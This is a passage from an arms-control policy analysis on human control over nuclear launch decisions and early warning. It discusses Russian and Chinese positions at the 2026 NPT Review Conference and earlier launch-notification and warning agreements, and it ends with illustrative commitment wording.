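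The submission also lists phrases that Russia does not want in international discussion, including "meaningful human control", "form and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Russia considers them unrelated to law and useful only for politicising the debate. Yet its 2026 national report uses the words "involvement and judgment" to describe its own practice, so Russia apparently accepts such terms when it can define them itself.

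The Russian delegation may also have recognised the source of the conference wording. Viet's second draft contained "control and involvement", the phrase from the 2022 working paper in which three Western governments condemned Russia. Russia's own report was evidence only of what Russia would write about itself, although Strategic Simplicity had reasonably expressed the hope before the conference that it showed a willingness to accept language on human control.

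### The wrong forum, a bad precedent or a bargaining chip?

Russia might have objected to the venue. It wants states to discuss military AI mainly in the expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets under a UN convention on conventional arms, or in the Disarmament Commission. It accuses the organisers of the REAIM summits of writing standards in a small circle and then offering them to everyone else. But its submission also accepts discussion within existing arms-control and non-proliferation regimes, which would include the NPT. NPT conferences work by consensus, as does the Disarmament Commission, and Vorontsov praised consensus in the Commission as a guarantee that every state's interests count.

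Russia also resists new rules in the venue it prefers. In October, Kitson's *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (2026) reported that Moscow had refused to back an immediate ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A month later, a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), said both states looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules at a meeting in Geneva. By the end of that week, Russia was holding up the talks, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). Moving the human-control paragraph to another forum would therefore not remove Russia's objection.

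A narrower version of this explanation is that the subject lies outside the NPT. An earlier *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Belousov, 2026), delivered in the general debate on 29 April, called the treaty itself "the only international legal benchmark for us" on disarmament. The treaty does not address how a state decides to launch. However, it does not address emerging technologies either, and Russia was ready to accept a final draft that mentioned discussions about them.

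Fear of a precedent fits the evidence better. Other parties could have cited a conference text against Russia in 2031, and the call for "full and effective" human control would have raised the question of who judges effectiveness. On the last day, Russia also rejected a plan for other parties to question the nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. In March, Davis (2026) had written in *Russia Concerned About Upcoming NPT Review* that Moscow was warning against "politicized" agendas that might constrain its freedom of action, and saw a wider pattern of avoiding accountability. Davis is a harsh critic of Russia and does not discuss AI, but the delegation behaved much as Davis's analysis would suggest.

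Russia does not refuse all openness. Its national report included detailed figures for its nuclear arsenal, although they dated from 2022. By comparison, the United States had released no new figures since 2024, and France had just decided to disclose less. But Russia chose what to publish and did not have to answer questions about it, so the report is consistent with the explanation above. The paragraph would have set a weak precedent, with no inspections or reporting, but Russia had nothing to gain from it because it had already claimed credit for human control in its own words.

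Bargaining, the motive Sethi and Samudra suspect, is the least convincing explanation for Russia's objection. Russia does make progress on risk reduction depend on changes in Western policy. But negotiators who withhold a concession normally let the other side know what they want in return, and no published account has the Russian delegation doing so for this paragraph.

### Perimeter and the warning network

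Russia might also have been protecting a weapon or command system that the paragraph would have called into question. The obvious candidate is Perimeter, which the Soviet military put on duty in the mid-1980s to order retaliation if an attack killed the leaders or cut them off. Most public knowledge of it comes from a few former Soviet officers and officials, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which draws on Yarynich.

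According to these accounts, the leadership activates Perimeter in a crisis. Sensors then look for the flashes, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on home territory, while the system checks whether its links to the high command still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, the authority to retaliate passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners considered a version with no crew and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Its present design is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the crew still has the same role.

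If Perimeter works as described, Russia could have accepted the draft paragraph and kept the system. The drafts of 13 and 17 May called only for human control over, and involvement in, decisions to use nuclear weapons, and people act at two points in Perimeter, when leaders activate it and when the crew fires the rockets. Perimeter is harder to reconcile with the Russian doctrine that the president decides, because the president would have given permission before knowing of any attack. A fully automatic version would breach both the doctrine and the paragraph, but there is no good evidence that one exists.

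Perimeter also responds to explosions that have already happened, so it is not an early-warning system. Yarynich argued that it made the world safer because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die can wait to see whether an alarm is real. A commitment to check warnings more carefully would therefore not threaten Perimeter, which might make the commitment easier for Russia to keep.

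The first draft called for human control over nuclear weapons "at all times", which could have been harder to reconcile with Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Putin announced in 2018. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a distant crew could not easily redirect or recall it. But Viet had dropped that wording by 13 May.

Russia has stronger reasons to protect its warning network. It had no working early-warning satellites for most of 2015 and probably has only about four now. Radars around its borders provide a second source of warning, but in May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck one at Armavir in southern Russia. A military with few satellites and vulnerable radars has less time to assess an attack and more to hide, including any software it uses to make up for the gaps. It is not publicly known whether trained models process Russian warning data.

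None of this explains Russia's objection in May 2026 very well, because no version of the paragraph mentioned early warning or required a state to describe its sensors. All of it would matter far more if a sponsor added early warning to the text, because Russia could then object on grounds of military secrecy as well as its dislike of outside standards.

### The texts Russia has accepted

Besides statements about itself, Russia has accepted the five leaders' statement of January 2022. Belousov told the conference that Russia had initiated that statement, and he accused the Western powers of moving away from it. Russia also accepts some practical duties towards other governments, such as notifying them of launches.

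| Text | Who set the terms | Russia's response |
|---|---|---|
| National report, 2026 | Russia | Volunteered an assurance of human judgment |
| Leaders' statement, January 2022 | The five together, leaving safeguards to "national measures" | Accepted, and says it initiated the statement |
| Existing launch notices and communication lines | Russia and its partners in each agreement | Says it will continue them |
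| Reference to discussing emerging technologies, Rev.4 | The conference, with no stated aim | Was ready to accept |
| Human-control paragraph, earlier drafts | The conference, with wording close to a Western text | Objected |
| Questions on national reports | The conference | Rejected |
| Norms of "responsible" military AI | Mainly Western governments, in Russia's view | Rejects |

Russia either wrote the terms of the texts it accepted or those terms required its consent, and none of the texts gave others a say in how its officers and computers handle a warning. When Russia gives notice of a launch, it tells another government what it is about to do without revealing how it would judge signs of a launch toward Russia.

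The drafts of the human-control paragraph included a clause welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' own statements, but Viet joined it to a call for human control by all five. Nobody has yet offered Russia the welcoming clause on its own. A sponsor could ask each of the five to state in its next national report which people check a warning before it reaches the leader, and then ask the conference only to take note of the answers. Russia might still decline to answer, citing secrecy, but it could not object that another government had written its commitment.

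## What will China accept, and in which forum?

Unlike Russia, China has joined another government in endorsing human control over nuclear use. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The one-sentence agreement does not cover early warning, and the two governments do not appear to have repeated it together since. China is building satellites and radars that could let it launch on warning, so a false alarm there would be more dangerous than it was a decade ago. Beijing might accept a general principle about confirming an attack, especially one tied to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but it is very unlikely to describe how its warning system works.

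### The sentence from Lima

The White House (2024) published one account of the meeting, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two. The ministry's first account was *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima*. A ministry spokesperson issued a fuller one about three and a half hours later. The table compares the three accounts' sentences on AI risk and nuclear use.

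| Subject | White House | First Chinese account | Second Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing the risks of AI systems | "Affirmed" | Absent | "Affirmed" |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "Affirmed" | "Stressed" | "Affirmed" |
| Prudence in developing military AI | "Stressed" | Absent | "Stressed" |

The second Chinese account matches Washington's almost completely, although the first, read alone, might suggest that Beijing had accepted less than Washington claimed. The two governments agree nearly word for word on the nuclear sentence, which makes it firmer evidence of China's position than an American official's report of a conversation would be.

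The sentence refers to a "decision" and has no equivalent to the 2022 working paper's phrase "informing and executing", so it leaves out the classification of signals and the advice that precede a decision. The United States had itself promised more than this since 2022. It is not known whether Chinese negotiators refused the longer wording or the Americans never asked for it.

Two months earlier, China had declined to adopt the Seoul Blueprint, which contains the longer wording. The word "informing" may have been the obstacle, but the Blueprint covered military AI in general, so China could have had other reasons. At a briefing, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied only that the two countries had no such agreement a year earlier and now did (White House, 2024).

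Sullivan made only a modest claim for the principle, calling it a place to start. He said nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and that the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in the field. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration would keep to the principle, he said he had no assurances.

The neighbouring sentence on military AI may be more relevant to warning. Software that interprets infrared signals for a missile-warning centre is military AI, so the promise to develop such technology in a "prudent and responsible manner" applies to it. But prudence is a weak standard, and each government would decide for itself whether it had been prudent.

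### What Trump and Xi have added

Several people hoped Trump and Xi would build on the Lima sentence when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they reaffirm it and then discuss how AI errors could cause escalation, perhaps with an "AI hotline". Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that more detailed talks about the 2024 understanding were possible.

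The two presidents agreed to talk about AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue, but did not mention nuclear systems. The two sides gave different accounts of what was said about nuclear weapons. Trump told reporters that he had received a very positive response to a proposal for "denuclearization". Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

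When Xi visited Washington in September, he urged that AI remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments would also take two more practical steps, setting up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speeding up work on military crisis communications. Neither was described as a nuclear measure, but both could help in a false alarm, because an officer who sees an apparent launch could ask the other side about it. This would work only if the other side answered, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

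The closest thing to a reaffirmation came from the Shenzhen summit in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had just returned from it, said Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that "SI", or superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

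Bessent's version would include the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which was covered in Lima, because a launch is plainly a major military action, but reporting an attack is not. Human "involvement" also requires less than human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

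There is also reason to wait for a Chinese text. After the May summit, the White House announced that the presidents had agreed on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes, but Davenport found that Chinese statements affirmed neither point. Bessent's account could be accurate and still omit any conditions Beijing attached.

### No first use, and a force that could fire early

In November 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) repeats the government's promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also describes China's general defence policy as "striking only after being attacked".

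For most of its nuclear history, China could keep that promise without fast warning. It had a small arsenal, stored most warheads apart from their missiles, and planned to retaliate after an attack had landed. A false alarm would have frightened its leaders, but their plans did not require them to act on it within minutes.

Evidence that China is moving toward launch on warning goes back more than a decade. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, written by researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, says that China could launch a counterstrike after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way but before they arrived, and that this would be consistent with no first use. The book is authoritative but does not set policy. In October 2019, President Putin said that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attack. In September 2020, the Pentagon's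 annual report on the Chinese military concluded that China intended to move to launch on warning with a larger force of missiles in silos. In 2021, independent researchers using commercial satellite images found roughly 300 new silos under construction.

In a more detailed report in December 2025, the Pentagon assessed that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars could then probably confirm the alert in time for leaders to order a counterstrike before the first warhead exploded. The Pentagon also estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos.

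The Pentagon has an interest in presenting China as a growing threat, and outsiders cannot check its figures on detection times. But commercial satellite images show the silos, and Beijing confirms the general direction. Its white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving, though it does not announce a policy of launching on warning. Chinese officials usually dismiss the Pentagon's reports as a pretext for expanding American forces, and the white paper says the modernisation is meant to ensure that China's weapons survive and deter an attack.

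China has a reasonable military case for better warning. In the white paper, China objects to Golden Dome, as Russia does, and to the stationing of American intermediate-range missiles in Asia. China has fewer missiles than Russia, so its planners have more reason to fear an American first strike backed by interceptors. Tianjiao Jiang, the Chinese scholar who wrote on China for the European Leadership Network, attributes China's build-up to a similar concern that other nuclear-weapon states have eroded the credibility of its ability to retaliate.

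Nevertheless, launch on warning makes the promise of no first use depend on sensors. If China fired in response to a false alarm, its leaders would believe they were retaliating, but China would have used nuclear weapons first, and the promise contains no exception for mistakes. A commitment to confirm an attack by independent means before responding would therefore protect a policy that Beijing calls its greatest contribution to arms control, and a sponsor could present the commitment that way.

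China's warning crews have also had less time than American or Russian ones to learn from experience which odd signals are harmless. Petrov faced the same problem in 1983, when the Soviet satellite system was new. If an alert takes four minutes to reach the command centre, leaders might have about 26 minutes before an intercontinental missile landed, but only six to eleven if a submarine fired from nearby. They would need some of that time to transmit an order. The American missiles in Asia carry conventional warheads, but radar cannot distinguish these from nuclear ones, so a conventional strike could look like the start of a nuclear one.

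These pressures make automated classification attractive, but it is not publicly known whether China uses trained models for it. The white paper says that strict rules and "reliable technical means" prevent unauthorised or accidental launches, and that units exactly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, the top military body. These safeguards stop a missile crew from acting alone, but they do not stop the commission from ordering a launch because of a false report.

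### What China has written about military AI

China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. In it, China asked countries, especially major powers, to develop the technology prudently, not to seek absolute military advantage through it, and to avoid causing strategic miscalculation. China also called for necessary human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life and warned against using immature technologies that could have serious consequences.

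The paper does not address nuclear command, and its passage on human-machine interaction concerns weapons, not sensors. Its warning about immature technology is more useful, because an advocate could fairly argue that a missile-warning model remains immature however well it performs in simulations. The reference to miscalculation also fits a false alarm. But Beijing wrote both as general advice and did not name any system that states should give up.

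China can be exacting about definitions when a restriction might affect its own weapons. In 2022 it proposed to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that states ban only "unacceptable" ones, which it defined by five features together: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, are impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want a weapon that met all five conditions. A ban on "fully autonomous" warning could likewise cover almost nothing, since almost any warning centre has somebody who can turn off the computer.

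The 2025 white paper reflects a more strategic concern, listing AI with missile defence, space and cyberspace as developments changing the balance between attack and defence. Jiang wrote that China intends to take a more active part in arms control for new technologies, but he considers them outside the scope of the NPT, despite their effect on nuclear risk. He presents this as a reason for broader cooperation, not as an objection, but a Chinese delegate could use the same argument to move discussion of AI out of a Review Conference.

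### Who should go first, and how much to disclose

China holds that the states with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should make deep cuts before the others join negotiations. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the United States and Russia each have several thousand. Applied to nuclear warning, China's principle would mean that Washington and Moscow should act first, since both have long kept missiles ready to launch on warning. This is partly fair, but the size of an arsenal does not affect whether an alarm is false, and a mistaken launch by any of the five could start a nuclear war.

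Beijing may be relaxing its demand for cuts before talks. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat it in his published remarks in Shenzhen. That same morning, however, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. The demand would matter less for a commitment on warning, which would not limit either side's number of weapons.

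Disclosure is the harder problem. According to the white paper, each state should decide for itself how open to be, given its own security, and openness about intentions matters more than openness about forces. China presents its no-first-use policy as its most practical form of transparency. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) expected the document to disappoint readers who wanted details of China's arsenal, and thought such details were never likely.

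This approach makes military sense for a state with fewer weapons, because an enemy who knows where they are has a better chance of destroying them. It also suits a declaration about human checks. "We will not retaliate before people have confirmed an attack from independent evidence" describes an intention and would not require China to name a radar. Another government could not verify it, but the same is true of a no-first-use pledge.

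National reports look less promising. China has submitted six, but Strategic Simplicity found in April 2026 that it had not yet submitted one for that year's conference. Sponsors who want each nuclear-weapon state to describe its checks on nuclear warning would first have to persuade Beijing to report at all. China might agree to include a sentence on policy but would probably oppose a standard list of questions, as it opposed standardised reports at the conference.

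China already takes part in one measure that reduces false alarms. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and China told several countries in advance about an intercontinental missile it fired into the Pacific in September 2024. In the white paper, it describes such notices as voluntary confidence-building.

### No reported objection in 2026

No published account of the 2026 Review Conference reports that China objected to the human-control paragraph, and those that name an opponent name only Russia. The second and third drafts' wording on decisions to employ nuclear weapons was close to what Xi had accepted in Lima, so China had little substantive reason to reject it. On 13 May, the day the second draft appeared, Chatham House mentioned reports of an emerging consensus at the conference.

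No Chinese objection was reported, but that does not show that China supported the paragraph. Once Russia had objected, China could get the same result by staying silent, without opposing the many developing states that wanted the text. It is also not known what Chinese diplomats said in the closed meetings.

The final drafts did include one line that matches China's thinking, which said that no risk-reduction measure suits every state. China had made the same point in its white paper six months earlier, citing differences among the five states' forces, policies and security. Other governments could also have proposed the line. If China did want it, it was probably objecting to common measures such as lower alert levels, not to having a person make the decision to launch.

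A paragraph that added early warning would test China's position in a way the 2026 drafts did not. Beijing could no longer rely on what it said in Lima. It would have to decide whether to accept a standard for a warning system it is still building, and some of its officers may want to keep the option of automating more of that system.

### The P5 process or direct talks

China chaired the P5 process from August 2024 to August 2025, with nuclear doctrine as its theme. In July 2024, it had ended bilateral talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risk, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round of these talks, in November 2023.

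Thomas Countryman, writing on the United States for the European Leadership Network, complains that China treats taking part in the P5 process as an adequate substitute for direct talks on security. A meeting of five states every few months cannot examine the particular ways American and Chinese warning systems might mislead each other. The most likely crisis between the two countries is over Taiwan, and Britain, France and Russia would have different roles in it.

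China also makes a case for the P5 process. In the white paper, Beijing calls the group an important platform for strategic communication and cites practical work, including its leadership on both editions of the glossary of nuclear terms. It also claims to have promoted the five leaders' statement of January 2022, for which Russia claims credit too. Jiang argues that disputes among the members should never stall the process. The group has another advantage for China, which its officials have less reason to mention. In bilateral talks China is the weaker nuclear power and faces questions about its build-up, while among the five it sits beside Britain and France, whose arsenals are smaller, and can ask all the others to adopt no first use.

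Jiang defends the P5 process, but not as a replacement for talks with Washington. He wanted China and the United States to use their coming summit to resume a dialogue on strategic stability as soon as possible. Using both is probably the better arrangement, because the five could agree on a principle about warning while pairs of states worked out privately how to contact each other when an alarm sounds.

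Recent American policy has made the choice of forum less clear. A senior US official told the Review Conference in April that Washington had given Russia, China and the P5 detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, though diplomats told the Arms Control Association that they could not confirm a written proposal. At a summit in Shenzhen, China then agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risk with the United States and Russia. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the declaration gave no time frame, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

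The Shenzhen announcement weakens the claim that Beijing will discuss nuclear risk only in the larger group, but it does not yet show that China will discuss more than principles in any forum. Before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) argued that progress would need sustained work by diplomatic, political and military experts, with clear instructions from the leaders. Early warning would be a natural subject for such experts if they meet. Otherwise, the P5 process remains the setting in which China has most consistently been willing to talk about doctrine.

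A sponsor could raise nuclear warning in the P5 process through China's proposal on no first use. China wants the five to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use, or at least to make a political statement, and Jiang reports that its disarmament ambassador is willing to discuss definitions and verification within the group. To define "first use", the five would have to decide whether a launch caused by a false alarm counts. If it does, they would then have to discuss what evidence a leader needs before concluding that another state has fired first. The United States, Britain, France and Russia could join that discussion while still rejecting the treaty, and China would find it hard to refuse because the question arises from its own draft.

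## What form could a commitment on warning take, judging by earlier agreements?

Governments have made commitments about missile warning since 1971. The ones they have visibly kept are commitments to announce launches in advance. They have also been willing to make declarations about their own practice that nobody can verify. The most ambitious plan, a warning centre run jointly by Americans and Russians, got no further than an empty building in Moscow. A commitment on AI in nuclear warning will therefore probably have to be a declaration or a duty to notify rather than a shared institution.

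| Text | Parties | Content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | United States and Soviet Union, now Russia | Immediate notice of unidentified objects on warning systems, or of interference with them | In force, with no end date |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | United States and Soviet Union, now Russia | Notice of every test or other launch of a long-range ballistic missile | In force, with no end date |
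| Statement at the 2000 Review Conference | The five nuclear-weapon states | None of their nuclear weapons is aimed at any state | Political statement, repeated in 2022 |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | United States and Russia | A shared centre for early-warning data | Never opened |
| Launch notification agreement, 2009 | China and Russia | Notice of space launches and of some ballistic missile launches | In force until 16 December 2030 |

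### The 1971 duty to report a strange signal

The 1971 agreement came out of the first strategic arms talks between Washington and Moscow. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a Pacific Forum study of launch notices (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), Soviet negotiators asked for safeguards against unauthorised launches and common action against attacks by third parties; the Americans wanted each side to report nuclear accidents, interference with warning systems, and missile launches towards the other.

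Article 3 follows the American list. Each government must notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries, and each government decides for itself whether it could.

Article 3 of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. This is the closest precedent for a duty to report false alarms, but it fits AI badly. Suppose a trained model labels sunlight on clouds as five missiles. The system has identified the objects, though wrongly, so the crew has nothing "unidentified" to report until someone doubts the label.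 Computers can also raise an alarm when there is nothing in the sky. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into NORAD's live warning system and showed crews a large Soviet attack. Article 3 arguably did not apply, and within a week Leonid Brezhnev had written to President Carter to complain.

It is not publicly known whether either government has ever sent a message under Article 3. But they have explained alarming behaviour to each other in other ways. On 11 September 2001, after a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon and cut the normal military links, the United States raised the alert level of its forces and worried about how Moscow would interpret the move. According to TIME, it used the one remaining line, at the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, to tell the Russian defence ministry that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

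Article 1 of the same agreement is a precedent for a different kind of promise. Each government undertook to maintain and improve its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". The five leaders promised much the same in January 2022, referring to "national measures". France and Britain signed their own accident agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977, so Russia has one with each of the three Western nuclear-weapon states. Alberque and colleagues list no such agreement with China.

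### Announcing a launch

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union must each give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Both countries had drafted rules on launch notices during the START negotiations. In May 1988 the United States proposed making them a separate agreement, and the two foreign ministers signed it at the end of that month. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* contains the text and official history.

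The notices reveal very little. For a launch from a submarine, a government need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean. It chooses how large an impact area to declare, and it can launch at any time within four days without sending an update. Either side can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice.

The agreement has outlasted START and its successor, New START, which expired in February 2026. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988. Russia said it was still sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023, and it notified Washington before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in 2024. Most of the compliance record is confidential, but neither side has accused the other of a breach. The risk reduction centres that carry the notices also kept working after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction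 Centers*).

Advance notice of a launch only helps if it reaches the people who monitor the warning systems. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached them.

China and Russia built more exceptions into their agreement of October 2009. It covers only ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres that one country fires in the general direction of the other. For the first five years, either government could withhold notice of a launch "in exceptional cases", and for the next five, it could withhold no more than two notices a year. Starting with a loose rule and agreeing in advance to tighten it might suit a commitment that makes military officers nervous. China's State Council (2020) announced a ten-year extension in December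 2020, and TASS reported the following October that the Russian parliament had ratified it. The notices are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well either side has complied.

### The centre that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information from their countries' warning systems. In June 2000, Clinton and Putin signed a detailed memorandum, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000). Its stated aims were to minimise the consequences of a "false missile attack warning" and to prevent such a warning from causing a launch. It addresses false warnings more directly than any other text in the table.

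Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to staff the centre in Moscow around the clock. Each government would report the launches its satellites and radars had detected, giving the time, class of missile, direction, and estimated place and time of impact. It would send these reports in close to real time if possible, without revealing which sensor had detected the launch. The staff were also supposed to resolve "possible ambiguous situations", so a Russian officer who saw an alarm could have asked an American colleague what the American satellites showed.

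A trial version had already worked. The two governments feared that the date change to 2000 might disrupt their computers, so 18 Russian officers spent the four weeks around New Year at a temporary monitoring centre in Colorado. Steinbruner writes in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that both sides reportedly found the experience very congenial.

Disputes over taxes and insurance held up the permanent centre. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. The memorandum had left liability for later and barred any building work, apart from design, until the two sides settled it. A Pentagon official told a seminar around 2001 that the problem "essentially boils down to diplomatic issues", according to a story reposted by Fox News (2015). The Bush administration then put the project under review. Steinbruner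 writes that the building stood abandoned by the summer of 2001.

In 2006 the United States and Russia settled the same tax and liability questions for another project, and American officials hoped to copy the solution. But the following spring two Russian officials said the centre now depended on whether the United States put ten missile interceptors in Poland, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. Russia did not want to reveal details of its warning system to a country deploying missile defences nearby. Presidents Obama and Medvedev were still discussing an exchange of warning data in June 2010, the month the memorandum's ten-year term ended. Alberque and colleagues write that the two governments gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

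Probably neither government wanted the centre enough to overrule its own tax lawyers and security services. Taxes were probably not the main obstacle, since the centre stayed shut even after officials had found a way to solve the tax problem. A shared building also gives reluctant officials more to object to, including visas, customs, staffing and secrecy, than a launch notice does, which is a short message sent over an existing line.

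Shared facilities are possible. NATO and Russia linked some of their air-traffic radars in 2011 to track hijacked aircraft, and practised together until 2013. They abandoned the arrangement in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. A joint warning centre might have closed too, when relations were at their worst and a false alarm was most likely to be believed.

Steinbruner also doubted the Moscow centre's plan for exchanging data. The two sides would share conclusions drawn from their sensor data without stating how uncertain those conclusions were, and he feared that such filtered information could create suspicion instead of reassurance. The problem would be worse if a trained model did the filtering, because an officer who receives "no launch detected" from a foreign model cannot judge how far to trust that report without knowing how often the model misses launches.

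### Missiles aimed at nobody

On 1 May 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states told the Review Conference in a joint statement that none of their nuclear weapons "are targeted at any State". Clinton and Yeltsin had made a similar promise to each other in 1994. The 2000 pledge required no inspectors, building or budget, and outsiders could not tell whether the five were keeping it. The leaders of the five states repeated the assurance in January 2022.

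Under the pledge, the United States set its land-based missiles to aim at open ocean, so that one fired by accident would be less likely to hit a city. But a crew can reload wartime targets in seconds or minutes, so the pledge does almost nothing to prevent a launch that a president orders because of a false alarm.

The statement is nevertheless the best evidence that all five states will speak jointly at an NPT conference about how they operate their forces. But they were on better terms in 2000 than they are now, and the statement did not require any of them to reveal anything.

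### Launch notices and admissions of error

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the parties lack shared security interests. The history above mostly supports this. Even among notification agreements, a wider one proved more fragile. Russia stopped sending launch notices under the multilateral Hague Code of Conduct in 2008, saying the United States was not complying, but the 1988 agreement between the two countries continued.

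This lesson is difficult to apply to AI in warning because satellites and radars cannot detect a change in a warning centre's software. The successful agreements concern launches, which are hard to hide from a country with those sensors. Washington would know if Moscow fired a long-range missile without notice, so each side can check the other without inspections.

The other difficulty is that announcing a planned test is much easier than admitting a mistake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use the hotlines the two countries had for such moments, and acknowledged the accident at a press conference about 48 hours later. India's conduct did not breach their launch notification agreement, which does not cover cruise missiles, but it suggests how a government might behave after a serious false alarm.

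A sponsor could choose among three forms of commitment. The sample sentences below do not come from any government.

### A line in each national report

An illustrative commitment could read, "Before we report a nuclear attack to our head of state or government as confirmed, trained personnel examine evidence independent of any automated assessment, and we never treat their silence as confirmation."

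This sentence would rule out showing a duty officer only a label, and it would rule out systems that pass a warning upwards as confirmed unless somebody objects. A government could still alert its leader at once if it marked the warning as unconfirmed. The sentence does not name a sensor, and it applies to old rule-based software as well as trained models. Britain could use it despite relying on American satellites to detect launches, because the independent evidence need not be British. The sentence does not cover missed launches, so a state that wanted to cover them would have to add something about checking discarded signals.

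The NPT review process is the natural place for this, because each of the five nuclear-weapon states could include the line in its own report without the others' agreement. Other parties could submit a working paper at the 2028 preparatory session asking for the line. A formal request from a Review Conference would be much harder to get, since it would need consensus, but it is not essential.

The five states considered a standard reporting form in 2012 and continued the work in 2013 under French leadership, according to their joint statements, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. China has since opposed standardised reports. France, which now chairs the P5 process again, could propose an optional shared heading on nuclear warning and leave each government to write its own text. This would be more likely to be accepted than a questionnaire.

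Outsiders could not verify that a government was telling the truth, but they could check whether it included the line, how it had changed the wording, and whether it dropped the line five years later. If a state wrote "trained personnel review all warnings" and left out the independent evidence, careful readers would have a clue about its system. Other parties can still raise the difference in their own statements, though the abandoned plan for conference sessions on national reports would have given them a set time to ask about it.

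### A joint declaration by the five

A commitment could read, "Each of us will ensure, through national measures, that people judge whether a warning of nuclear attack is genuine before our leaders act on it."

The P5 process could adopt this sentence if all five governments agreed. They could then present it at a preparatory session or at the 2031 Review Conference, as they did with the non-targeting statement in 2000. The declaration would stand even if the conference failed. If the other parties wanted to endorse it, they would need a separate consensus.

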